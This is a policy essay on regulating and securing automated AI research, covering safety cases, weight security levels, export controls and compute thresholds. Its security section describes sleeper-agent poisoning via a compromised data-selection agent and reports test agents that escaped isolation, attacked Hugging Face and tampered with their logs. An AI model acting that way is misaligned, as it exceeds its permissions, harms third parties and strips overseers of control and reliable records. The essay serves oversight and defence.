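Legislators could require a company to prepare a safety case, get official approval or carry out a human review before a model starts research work. These are the main options, and they differ a good deal in cost.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's August report already looks much like one. In it, Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that its safeguards would probably prevent known kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe through internal use. The company also lists reasons it might be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, or that their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger. It describes a review process before internal deployment as well. A legal duty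 would extend this practice to companies that don't do it voluntarily. It could also require the argument before the work begins, whereas the August report came out a month after the period it covered.

The weakness of a safety case is that the company assesses its own work. Under an approval system, a regulator would have to accept the company's argument before the company could proceed. METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence but disagreed about whether the July models might have crossed the threshold, which is a good reason to want a binding second opinion.

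The main objection is that requiring approval would slow ordinary engineering. Internal models can change every day, and the same model that designs a training run may also fix a broken spreadsheet. If every change meant waiting even a fraction of the 11 weeks that METR's assessment took, engineers would stop improving their tools or stop reporting the improvements. Approval would also slow safety research, which uses the same models.

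This objection is convincing against requiring approval for every new version of a model. It is weaker if the requirement depends on what the model is permitted to do. A company might need approval the first time it lets a model launch large training runs without a person's consent, or change the software that monitors it. Staff could still retrain the model as often as they liked within its existing permissions. The EU code of practice already contains a version of this idea, as it gives access to additional tools as an example of a change that calls for an updated model report. The rule would also need some test of capability, because a model can become far more capable while its permissions stay the same.

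Human review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, so if a law required a person to check every line of code, research would slow sharply or people would approve code without reading it. The second outcome is arguably worse, because the records would show oversight that hadn't taken place. A more realistic law would require a person's consent for a shorter list of decisions, which could include starting a major training run, weakening a safeguard, and giving agents access to new systems.

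Legislators don't yet know enough to write a good list of the decisions inside AI companies that matter most. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect information on how companies decide to expand internal use, where AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions, and how people oversee them. Legislators could require companies to report this information first, then use the reports to identify the decisions that belong on the list.

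The other serious objection is that a legal threshold could be out of date by the time it takes effect. Anthropic revised its own threshold within six months, so a law that had copied the February version would now contain a definition the company had replaced. A fixed threshold based on computing power would instead let increasingly capable models through as software improves, because companies could reach the same level of ability with less computation.

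Given this uncertainty, IFP, an American think tank, proposes if-then thresholds, in which a government specifies in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and what happens if a company reaches them. For the near term, it recommends laws on incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency about risk management. It also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, develop guidelines on managing rapid capability gains. It says new policies should avoid penalising more cautious companies or creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

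An approval system could easily fail that last test. An official with the power to delay a company's research for safety reasons could also delay it to help a competitor or punish a critic. Narrow grounds for refusal, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would reduce this risk but not remove it.

Waiting also has risks. IFP warns that after a serious incident, the public and politicians may demand much cruder measures, and cites a recent proposal to ban AI data centres as an example. Because legislation is slow, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. A legislature could do this by putting the duty into law now and letting an agency set and revise the threshold. This would give the agency considerable power, but the legislature wouldn't have to pass a new law each time the technology changed.

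Some gaps in existing law could be closed without making engineers wait for permission. California and New York could define "extensive" internal use, for instance by the number of staff who rely on a model or the share of experiments it runs. They could also require companies to notify the state when a model begins to do research, and protect any employee who reports a serious incident. The EU could clarify whether companies must submit a detailed report for a model they use only internally.

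## Protecting model weights, research secrets and research agents

The laws in the previous section bind the company that trains a model, but not someone who copies the model and runs it elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. A company's model weights, research methods and research agents all become more useful to an attacker as the company automates its research, and each needs a different kind of protection.

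### Stolen weights as a research workforce

The weights of a frontier model are stored in a file of several terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that a thief who has the file needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, which the weights may reveal. Nobody can then monitor the stolen copy or take it back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

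A stolen model is worth less today than it might be later, because it still needs direction from people with good research judgement. If models could do all of the research themselves, a thief would no longer need those people. Chan and colleagues' very rough central estimate is that even a thief with a hundredth of OpenAI's computing power could run about 200,000 AI researchers, many times the research staff of any frontier company.

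How much a thief gains from stealing a research agent's weights depends on how many chips the thief has. A criminal gang with a few rented servers could run a small team of AI researchers, while a state with its own AI industry could run a huge one. IFP therefore expects foreign governments to make such weights a priority target and to use them to automate the training of their own models. It estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months and considers even that lead fragile because of the risk of theft.

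### Research secrets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies could protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, such as a new way to clean training data. These techniques matter because, about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance.

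Limiting how fast data can leave a server protects model weights better than research secrets, which may be only a few lines of code or an idea in someone's head. If a company capped a server's uploads at one megabyte per second, sending out two terabytes of weights would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A five-kilobyte note on a better training method would take five milliseconds, and an employee could memorize it. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 said that some of the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

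Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to use it.

When research speeds up, a company's methods go out of date sooner, but a lead of any given length also represents more progress. A thief who catches up on six months of the company's methods gains what used to be a year of progress if research moves at twice the old pace, and five years if it moves at ten times the old pace. A single theft would therefore lose its value quickly, while continuing access would become more valuable. That should make a recruited employee or a compromised research agent more attractive to a spy than a one-off break-in.

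Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, meaning that staff see only the parts of the research they need. Automation makes this harder. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an employee material from a project she isn't allowed to see. A company that trains models on its own internal documents also puts some of its secrets into the weights. The RAND framework's second-highest level of protection for secrets forbids AI coding assistants that run outside the company's local systems, and its highest level forbids anyone from working in more than one compartment. Companies value research agents partly because the agents can connect work from many projects, so the strictest rules would remove much of the benefit.

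### Research agents as insiders

An attacker can do harm without stealing model weights or research secrets. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromises a research agent inside a laboratory could subtly influence the development of future AI systems.

An attacker could manipulate an agent that selects training data for the next model into keeping a few thousand harmful documents. Those documents could teach the new model to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase, and then to follow the attacker's instructions. The company's testers wouldn't know the phrase, so the model would pass its evaluations, and the company would then use it to help develop its successor. Tools that look for stolen data wouldn't detect the attack, because no large file would leave the company. IFP calls such a model a "sleeper agent" and adds that one can also arise by accident in training.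 Chan and colleagues describe a related danger without an outside attacker, in which a misaligned system "poisons" the development of its successor.

Some of the methods companies use to guard against untrustworthy employees also work for AI agents. A company can give an agent narrow permissions, require a second approval for important actions and keep a complete log. But it can't deter an agent with the threat of prosecution, and copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one copy may work on thousands.

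### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines each security level by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
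| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, hardware protection for monitoring logs, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

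At SL5, weights that aren't serving customers sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. The company makes its own software and hardware or gets them from an extremely reliable source. If a critical system fails, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if the system stays down.

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2, but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. SL5 is therefore an informed guess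 about what would be enough.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5, the strongest level of protection, was not yet possible. SecurityWeek reported at the time that companies might need five years, until 2029, to put the necessary measures in place. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates research projects lasting months by mid-2028, so SL5 could arrive after the models that most need it.

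RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) seems more optimistic, since it presents an SL5 facility that a builder could start on now with proven technology, but the facility only runs finished models. Its hardware lets data travel in only one direction, its software is fixed, and few people can enter, so researchers who change their code many times a day couldn't work there. The design leaves open how a company could develop new models at the same level of security.

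Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, try to narrow this gap. They want standards that are designed for particular uses, interfere with productivity as little as possible, and can be updated continually.

The think tank IFP says that no commercial AI data centre is close to SL5 and that AI companies can't currently prevent well-resourced state groups from stealing their weights. In RAND's terms, that puts the companies below SL4. IFP is assessing the industry as a whole, and an audit of a particular company might find better or worse security. For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already have the basic protections of the lower levels.

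### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. Without any outsider recruiting or hijacking them, the agents found a way to communicate, accessed the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get private information. According to IFP, they also took control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, apparently to understand how the test's scoring worked.

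OpenAI was slow to discover its role in the attack. According to OpenAI's incident report and Fortune's coverage, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic then searched for similar attacks by its own models and found three.

The agents were working on hacking tests, so ordinary research agents may be less likely to behave this way, but they often have much more access. The incident shows that a company can't treat agents as isolated if they can all reach the same software or storage, because anything they share can become a way to communicate. Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their activity. A company therefore needs to keep its logs where agents can't change them, which RAND listed as an SL4 measure in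 2024. It also needs someone, or some software, with the authority to stop a run immediately, because a log that staff read a week later helps with the investigation but doesn't prevent the attack.

Because the models stayed on OpenAI's servers, the company could shut them down once it knew. IFP worries that future models might copy their own weights to rented servers, after which no single organisation could reliably turn them off. Limits on outgoing data would make copying the weights harder for both a model and a human thief. The risk of models copying themselves strengthens the case for weight security, even for people who doubt that foreign spies are the main danger.

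### Security guidelines and how to enforce them

Companies can't just adopt an existing standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most commonly used standards were not designed for AI training. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. The law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, describes the draft as an analysis of the threats that will affect the design of security guidelines, so the guidelines themselves are still to come.

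IFP recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA) write guidelines for protecting weights, particularly at SL4 and SL5. The NSA knows how state attackers work, and few companies do. But strong security slows research, so under guidelines alone, a company that adopts it while its rivals don't will fall behind them.

A separate RAND report outlines four ways to get companies to comply. The government could enforce standards on high-risk developers, or approve developers for federal use. An industry consortium could certify its members. Companies could also regulate themselves, with government help on standards, intelligence and technical expertise. Direct enforcement best addresses the competition problem, because it also applies to companies that don't want federal contracts. The consortium would be quicker to set up, but its members would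 have a commercial interest in keeping the standard low.

Governments could make the lower security levels compulsory soon, since experts mostly agree on what those involve. For SL4 and SL5, they would probably do better to publish guidelines and pay for trials first, because a law now would lock in measures that some experts consider useless. Companies would still need to start early on buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, which can all take years.

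### A secure facility and isolated work

IFP wants government agencies to build a prototype at SL4 or SL5 where a company could move very sensitive weights in an emergency. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. The agencies could also test dangerous models there with less risk of escape.

This is probably the best value of the options, but it solves a limited problem. RAND's 2024 report warns that a thief can still take any less secure copy. Moving a model into the facility therefore helps only if the company deletes its other copies or guards them equally well. A company that uses the model for daily research will want to keep those copies. A government would have to decide beforehand when a transfer is necessary and what research the company must give up.

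Companies could instead isolate only some of their work. Hacking tests are the obvious candidate after July, since a test environment needs no connection to real targets. Companies could also isolate any job in which an agent could alter a future model's training data or safeguards. Staff would inspect the results before anything left the isolated system. Ordinary coding could continue under lighter rules.

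Isolation would slow the work. Agents couldn't download a missing software package or read a new paper, and people would have to carry approved material in and check every result that came out. The delay is easier to justify for a few dangerous tasks than for a whole company, but the choice of which tasks to isolate needs regular review because an update may make a harmless coding agent good at hacking.

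### Counterintelligence and less outside scrutiny

IFP also recommends that the FBI, NSA and CIA help companies detect espionage. The agencies would advise on monitoring software, physical surveillance and restrictions on information, and run operations to track and mislead spies, including AI agents acting as spies. The workshop experts' view that human sources are the most important threat to research secrets supports this recommendation. Companies can screen new employees, but they have little means of learning that a foreign service has approached one of them.

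The measures become very intrusive at the upper levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list limits on foreign travel, duties to report personal relationships and reviews of social media posts. At the highest level, staff might live on site. Some researchers would leave, and companies that required government clearances would lose many noncitizens. Progress might then slow for reasons unrelated to safety, and fewer people would remain to notice mistakes.

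Security can also keep out the people meant to check on the company. An auditor needs to look at many parts of the research together, which compartmentalisation is designed to prevent. An employee who sees only one project may not realise that the company is breaking its own rules. IFP acknowledges that equipment outsiders use to verify what a data centre is doing can also give attackers a way in, so the prototype secure facility can't also be fully verifiable.

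Embedded evaluators could help by working inside the secure area, under the same vetting and searches as staff, and publishing conclusions without the underlying secrets. A government that requires strong security should guarantee them access across compartments, and protect any employee who takes a concern to them. Otherwise a company could use security rules to hide problems.

Close cooperation would also give intelligence agencies early knowledge of the most capable models, and perhaps access to them. Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret access to frontier systems could use them against existing institutions, for instance by persuading key decision-makers. The agencies might also want to use the models of the company they are helping to protect in their own operations, which would give them a reason to overlook its safety problems. Oversight of these arrangements should therefore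 include someone with the necessary clearance who answers to the legislature and is independent of the company and the agencies.

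## Computing power and export controls

Anyone who uses a research agent, whether they built it or stole it, needs chips to run it. Chips may be the only input that a company with automated researchers can't copy. If so, whoever controls the chip supply also has considerable control over the pace of automated research. But if careful thinking can replace most experiments, chips and export controls matter less.

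### Why chips may become scarce

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and 10,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips each. If it adds AI agents until its research workforce is 100 times as large, each researcher, human or AI, has only one chip for experiments, and the agents also need chips to run on. The laboratory then has far more ideas than it can test, and most of its workforce is waiting to run experiments.

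The extra workers can make up for some of the shortage of computing power. They can plan each experiment more carefully, test ideas on much smaller models, stop a failing run in its first hour and learn more from old results. How far this can go is an open question, which economists would describe in terms of the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

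F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is computing power for research, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so more of one can make up for less of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like bricks and bricklayers. When σ is 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, so extra labour alone achieves nothing. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

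In this example, compute and labour have equal weights, and labour rises from 1 to 100 while compute stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1, so F is 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/100), or about 2. With an elasticity of 1, F is the square root of 100, or 10. With an elasticity of 2, the exponents are one half, so F is (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. The table adds two variations.

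| Change from the starting point | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labour, same compute | 2 times the research | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times the labour, same compute | 2 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |
| 100 times the labour, half the compute | 1 time (no gain) | 7 times | 29 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, adding agents can at most double a laboratory's research. Losing half its chips would then halve its research, while at an elasticity of 2 its research would fall by only about 5%.

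The elasticity also changes the condition for automated research to keep accelerating. If the elasticity is above 1, r, the returns to research effort, must be greater than 1. If it is below 1, r no longer determines the outcome, because the fixed supply of compute caps research effort. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an intelligence explosion without AI.

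The supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, though this feedback loop is slower than one that runs through software. A compute bottleneck would therefore limit the growth of research effort to roughly that of the chip supply, which is still fast.

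### Two models, opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute and researchers are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, chip rental prices and compute, and assumed that AI did none of the research labour before 2025.

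In a baseline model that counts raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58. The two would then be strong substitutes, and an intelligence explosion could run on existing chips.

The other model counts only experiments close to the scale of the best current models. If a laboratory doubles its research chips while its main training runs also double in size, it can run no more of these experiments than before. By this measure compute became more expensive, since the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements. Adding agents without adding experiments would then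 produce almost no progress.

Both results have serious weaknesses. The baseline estimate falls to 1.49 using only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 using a different calculation of compute prices, which would put it on the other side of the dividing line. The paper also points out that adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changes the answer, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure.

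The frontier-experiments estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but this is less reassuring than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This ratio determines how many frontier experiments are possible, so that number never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed.

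The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Part of the gap may arise because experiments and training runs are classified differently in the two estimates. An error in the ratio doesn't matter if it was by the same factor every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

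Later theoretical work has not resolved the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, explicitly leaves compute bottlenecks out of its model.

### What data would decide between them

The two models differ on whether useful experiments must grow as the largest training runs do. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Companies could test this by searching their records for the smallest experiment that showed the benefit of each improvement used in a frontier model. If that size has stayed about the same for several years while training runs grew, compute is a weak constraint. If it has grown in step with them, the pessimistic model is closer to the truth.

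If AI research agents became better than people at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones, each chip would yield more useful experiments, and computing power might limit AI research less than it did in 2024.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct method, in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compares their progress. Because this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour instead of human labour or, more cheaply still, asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers who want a bigger budget may give biased answers, but even rough answers would help, because existing estimates of how much extra labour contributes to progress range from almost nothing to almost everything.

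Governments could meanwhile watch for signs of a compute bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires AI R&D productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9%, and it has been increasing. If compute became the limiting factor, this figure should start to fall even as models improved. Outsiders can't calculate it properly without knowing how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running research agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running research agents.

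### What follows for chip controls

If two countries have each automated AI research but one has a tenth of the other's chips, that country starts with a tenth of the other's research effort in the equal-weights example. This holds whatever the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, because the country has a tenth of the chips for experiments and can run only a tenth as many agents. Chip controls therefore work at first even if compute and labour are good substitutes.

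If better software lets both countries run ten times as many agents on the same chips, the effect on the smaller country depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, it gains almost nothing, because it was short of experiments rather than workers. At an elasticity of 2, its research effort rises about ninefold, to nearly the level at which the larger country started. The larger country has also moved ahead, so the controls still preserve a lead, but they no longer prevent the smaller country from accelerating.

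In that case, controls impose a delay about as long as it takes to make software ten times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress that range from about threefold a year for the main stage of training to tenfold for the whole process. If the computing power needed to run agents fell at those rates, the delay would be between one and two years. The same advantage in chips would produce a shorter delay as automation sped up research. A policymaker who believes this version should care relatively more about protecting research secrets and less about the last few per cent of smuggled chips.

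IFP, which argues for tighter controls, estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. It thinks this advantage could exceed 100 times if the US government closed the remaining gaps in export controls, but expects that to add only several months to the American lead. IFP also quotes an industry estimate that the lead would grow by about seven months if Chinese companies were prevented from training on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. If these figures are right, stopping distillation would extend the lead by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in the chip advantage. The two policies also support each other, because companies with few chips have to keep their models small, and small models learn less from distillation.

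### US controls at the end of 2026

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China but has wavered over the next tier down. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, after years in which it would normally have refused them. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) lists the conditions: an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, shipments to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's domestic sales, and the US government took a 25% charge. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, but Beijing indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling them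 to China by November.

Export controls can also target the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls already cover them. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light, and there is no countrywide ban on selling them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC widely uses these older machines to make its 7-nanometre chips, and that China has no domestic equivalent for mass production.

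Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. Townhall's *Trump Admin Slams the Door on China’s AI Loophole* (2026) describes a rule of 16 November under which overseas data centres with advanced American chips need an export licence to rent out significant computing power to companies in countries like China. Operators must investigate their customers or risk severe penalties. HeadTopics' *Trump administration restricts remote access to US AI chips* adds that sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need case-by-case licences because of the risk of diversion. HeadTopics reports that the rule takes effect immediately, while Townhall mentions a 90-day grace period.

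Congress was close to going further. By early December, according to Eastland, negotiators had agreed to include three bills in the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring.
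- The MATCH Act would extend controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to adopt them too.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) notes that the White House wrote the remote-access provisions but had not endorsed the three bills.

### How well the controls work

Indirect evidence suggests that a lot of computing power reaches China despite the controls. IFP estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has only ten times as much to use. These figures imply that China has five to ten times as much computing power as it produces, so 80% to 90% of it comes from abroad. The calculation is rough, and China obtained much of this foreign computing power legally, through licensed sales and cloud services. IFP also blames smuggling and weak enforcement of rules meant to stop foreign factories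 from making chips for Chinese front companies.

The White House has said that Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train Kimi K3, which IFP describes as China's best model, on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand. If that is correct, a ban on shipping those chips to China had little effect on the model that mattered most. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China.

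The November rule closes the legal cloud route, but an operator can comply only if it knows who its real customer is. A Chinese developer could set up a company in Singapore that rents chips in Malaysia through a broker, and the operator would see a Singaporean name on the contract. The developer could also rent modest amounts from several operators, each below what counts as "significant". American security agencies have already accused Chinese companies of similarly spreading their distillation work over many providers to avoid detection. Tracking the chips doesn't solve this problem, since a chip in Thailand can be at its declared location while it trains a Chinese model.

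Location tracking should help more against smuggling. Nvidia and other companies had called it untested and possibly infeasible, but in December Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use software that can report the chips' location. This requirement weakens the technical objection to the Chip Security Act.

A deeper objection is that export controls push rivals to use computing power more efficiently. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue that American controls had this effect on Chinese developers, citing DeepSeek, which built models that activate only some of their parts for each word and compress what they hold in memory. The argument has some force, although DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to cut its costs, and American companies can use the same ideas on far more chips. Automation could strengthen the argument,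 because research agents are well suited to finding efficiency gains. If compute and labour are substitutes, a rival that automates its research gets a large workforce to look for them.

Replacing the hardware takes longer. ASML's chief financial officer has argued that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML has an interest in saying so, because it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. The claim is still plausible over a decade, but it matters less to someone worried about the next few years, when leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research.

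The same timescale limits what equipment controls can do. Under the Senate version of the MATCH Act, Washington would first negotiate with allies for 150 days, with a possible extension of 90. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the United States might not impose controls on foreign suppliers until late summer 2027, and fewer new machines would reduce China's chip output only gradually after that. Restricting repairs would work sooner, because chipmakers depend on repairs to keep production running. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service advanced Chinese plants, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. Congress has softened this part of the bill, so foreign companies would need American permission for such work instead of facing an outright ban. The Dutch government still opposes the bill, and without its cooperation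 Washington would have to enforce the rules against ASML, an ally's most important technology company.

Lost revenue is a weaker objection to export controls on chips than to controls on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia's chief executive once estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, and money from sales pays for research. But IFP points out that AI chips are in short supply, so each one sold to China is one fewer for American organisations. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell most of the same output elsewhere, whereas the equipment maker ASML may find it harder to replace a fifth of its sales.

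Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends partly on the elasticity, which nobody knows. Controls on remote access and on the newest chips look like the best options because they take effect quickly and limit both the experiments a rival can run and the number of agents it can start with.

### Why the size of one training run is a poor threshold

Governments also use compute at home to decide which models a law covers. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Such thresholds made sense when the main sign of a dangerous model was a huge training run. A company can calculate the figure in advance, and a small developer knows immediately that the law isn't aimed at it.

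The compute used in a final training run is a poor measure of automated research. If nine-tenths of a company's research compute goes to experiments, the final run is a small part of the activity that a government wants to follow. Cunningham and colleagues report similar proportions for Chinese companies and for an open family of models.

A training threshold also leaves out the computing used to run the finished model. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a model with half a trillion weights needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to process 750 tokens. If a research agent uses 500,000 tokens in a working day, as Chan and colleagues estimate, it needs about 5 × 10^17 operations a day. At that rate, 10^26 operations, California's training threshold, would cover nearly 190 million agent workdays, enough to run 750,000 agents for a year. A company could use all of that computing for research without adding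 to the model's training total. The estimate is rough, but the omission would be large even if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

A fixed limit on training computation also weakens as software improves. If software efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years. If automation doubled the pace of improvement, it would take about an eightieth. Developers can also stay under the limit through distillation, in which a student model gets much of its ability from a larger model that someone else paid to train. Legislators could keep lowering the limit, but the rules would gradually cover universities and small companies whose work poses no comparable risk.

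### Counting a company's research compute

One alternative is to set a threshold for the total computing power a company uses for research in a given period, including failed experiments, training runs and research agents. A company couldn't avoid this threshold by splitting a large run into several small ones or by improving one model continuously. The total also reflects what drives the feedback loop, because it includes both experiments and automated labour.

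A threshold based on a company's total research compute would count safety research, and perhaps a drug company's work on proteins, unless the law defined AI research narrowly. Companies rent from several cloud providers and work through subsidiaries and partners, so the law would have to add up their use across all of them. Better software would also let companies do more research while staying under the threshold. And if labour is a good substitute for compute, a company with modest research compute could still make rapid progress. The measure is therefore better for identifying companies that deserve attention than for judging how dangerous their research is.

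A limit on total computing power would raise further difficulties. Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable compute allowances to save energy and help smaller companies, not to restrain research. The simplest method they describe would give each company a fixed fraction of its past use, which would favour today's largest laboratories. Another would let a company produce as much as it likes if it is efficient enough. In automated research, this second method would reward the software improvements that drive the acceleration.

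### Separating research from customer service

A government could instead count the computing power used for research separately from that used to serve customers. IFP says that leading companies now use more computing power to develop new models than to serve existing ones. A rule that distinguished the two uses could apply to research without making AI scarcer for hospitals or schools. A government would also need this distinction if it asked companies to move computing power from research to customers.

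The same chips and the same model can serve customers or do AI research. An agent repairing a bank's software performs nearly the same operations as one repairing an AI company's training code. Training by trial and error makes the two uses even harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for customers. A company could also sell a subsidiary access to its model for AI research and record the work as a sale.

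A legal definition that separates research from service should depend on the purpose of the work and who benefits from it. Work for an unaffiliated customer would count as service, and work that produces code, data or findings for the company's own models would count as research. A customer conversation that later becomes training data would start as service and partly become research. Lawyers could settle such cases, but they would need evidence of what ran on the chips.

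### What data-centre operators could see

An operator that rents chips to an AI company knows who signed the contract, how many chips the company uses and for how long. It can also measure electricity use and how much data moves between chips and to the outside world. It normally can't read the data or the code, and customers have good reasons to want both kept private.

From these measurements, an operator could probably spot a large training run but could easily mistake automated research for serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks, while little traffic leaves the building. Serving customers tends to involve many small groups of chips, steady outside traffic and demand that rises and falls over the day. Research agents also run on small groups of chips, and a company could route their requests through the same public interface that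 its customers use.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data-centre operators to develop ways to pause specific automated research jobs. An operator with only outside measurements would often have to stop a whole cluster, including services that customers depend on. To stop only one project, it would need the company's own records of which team started each job and why.

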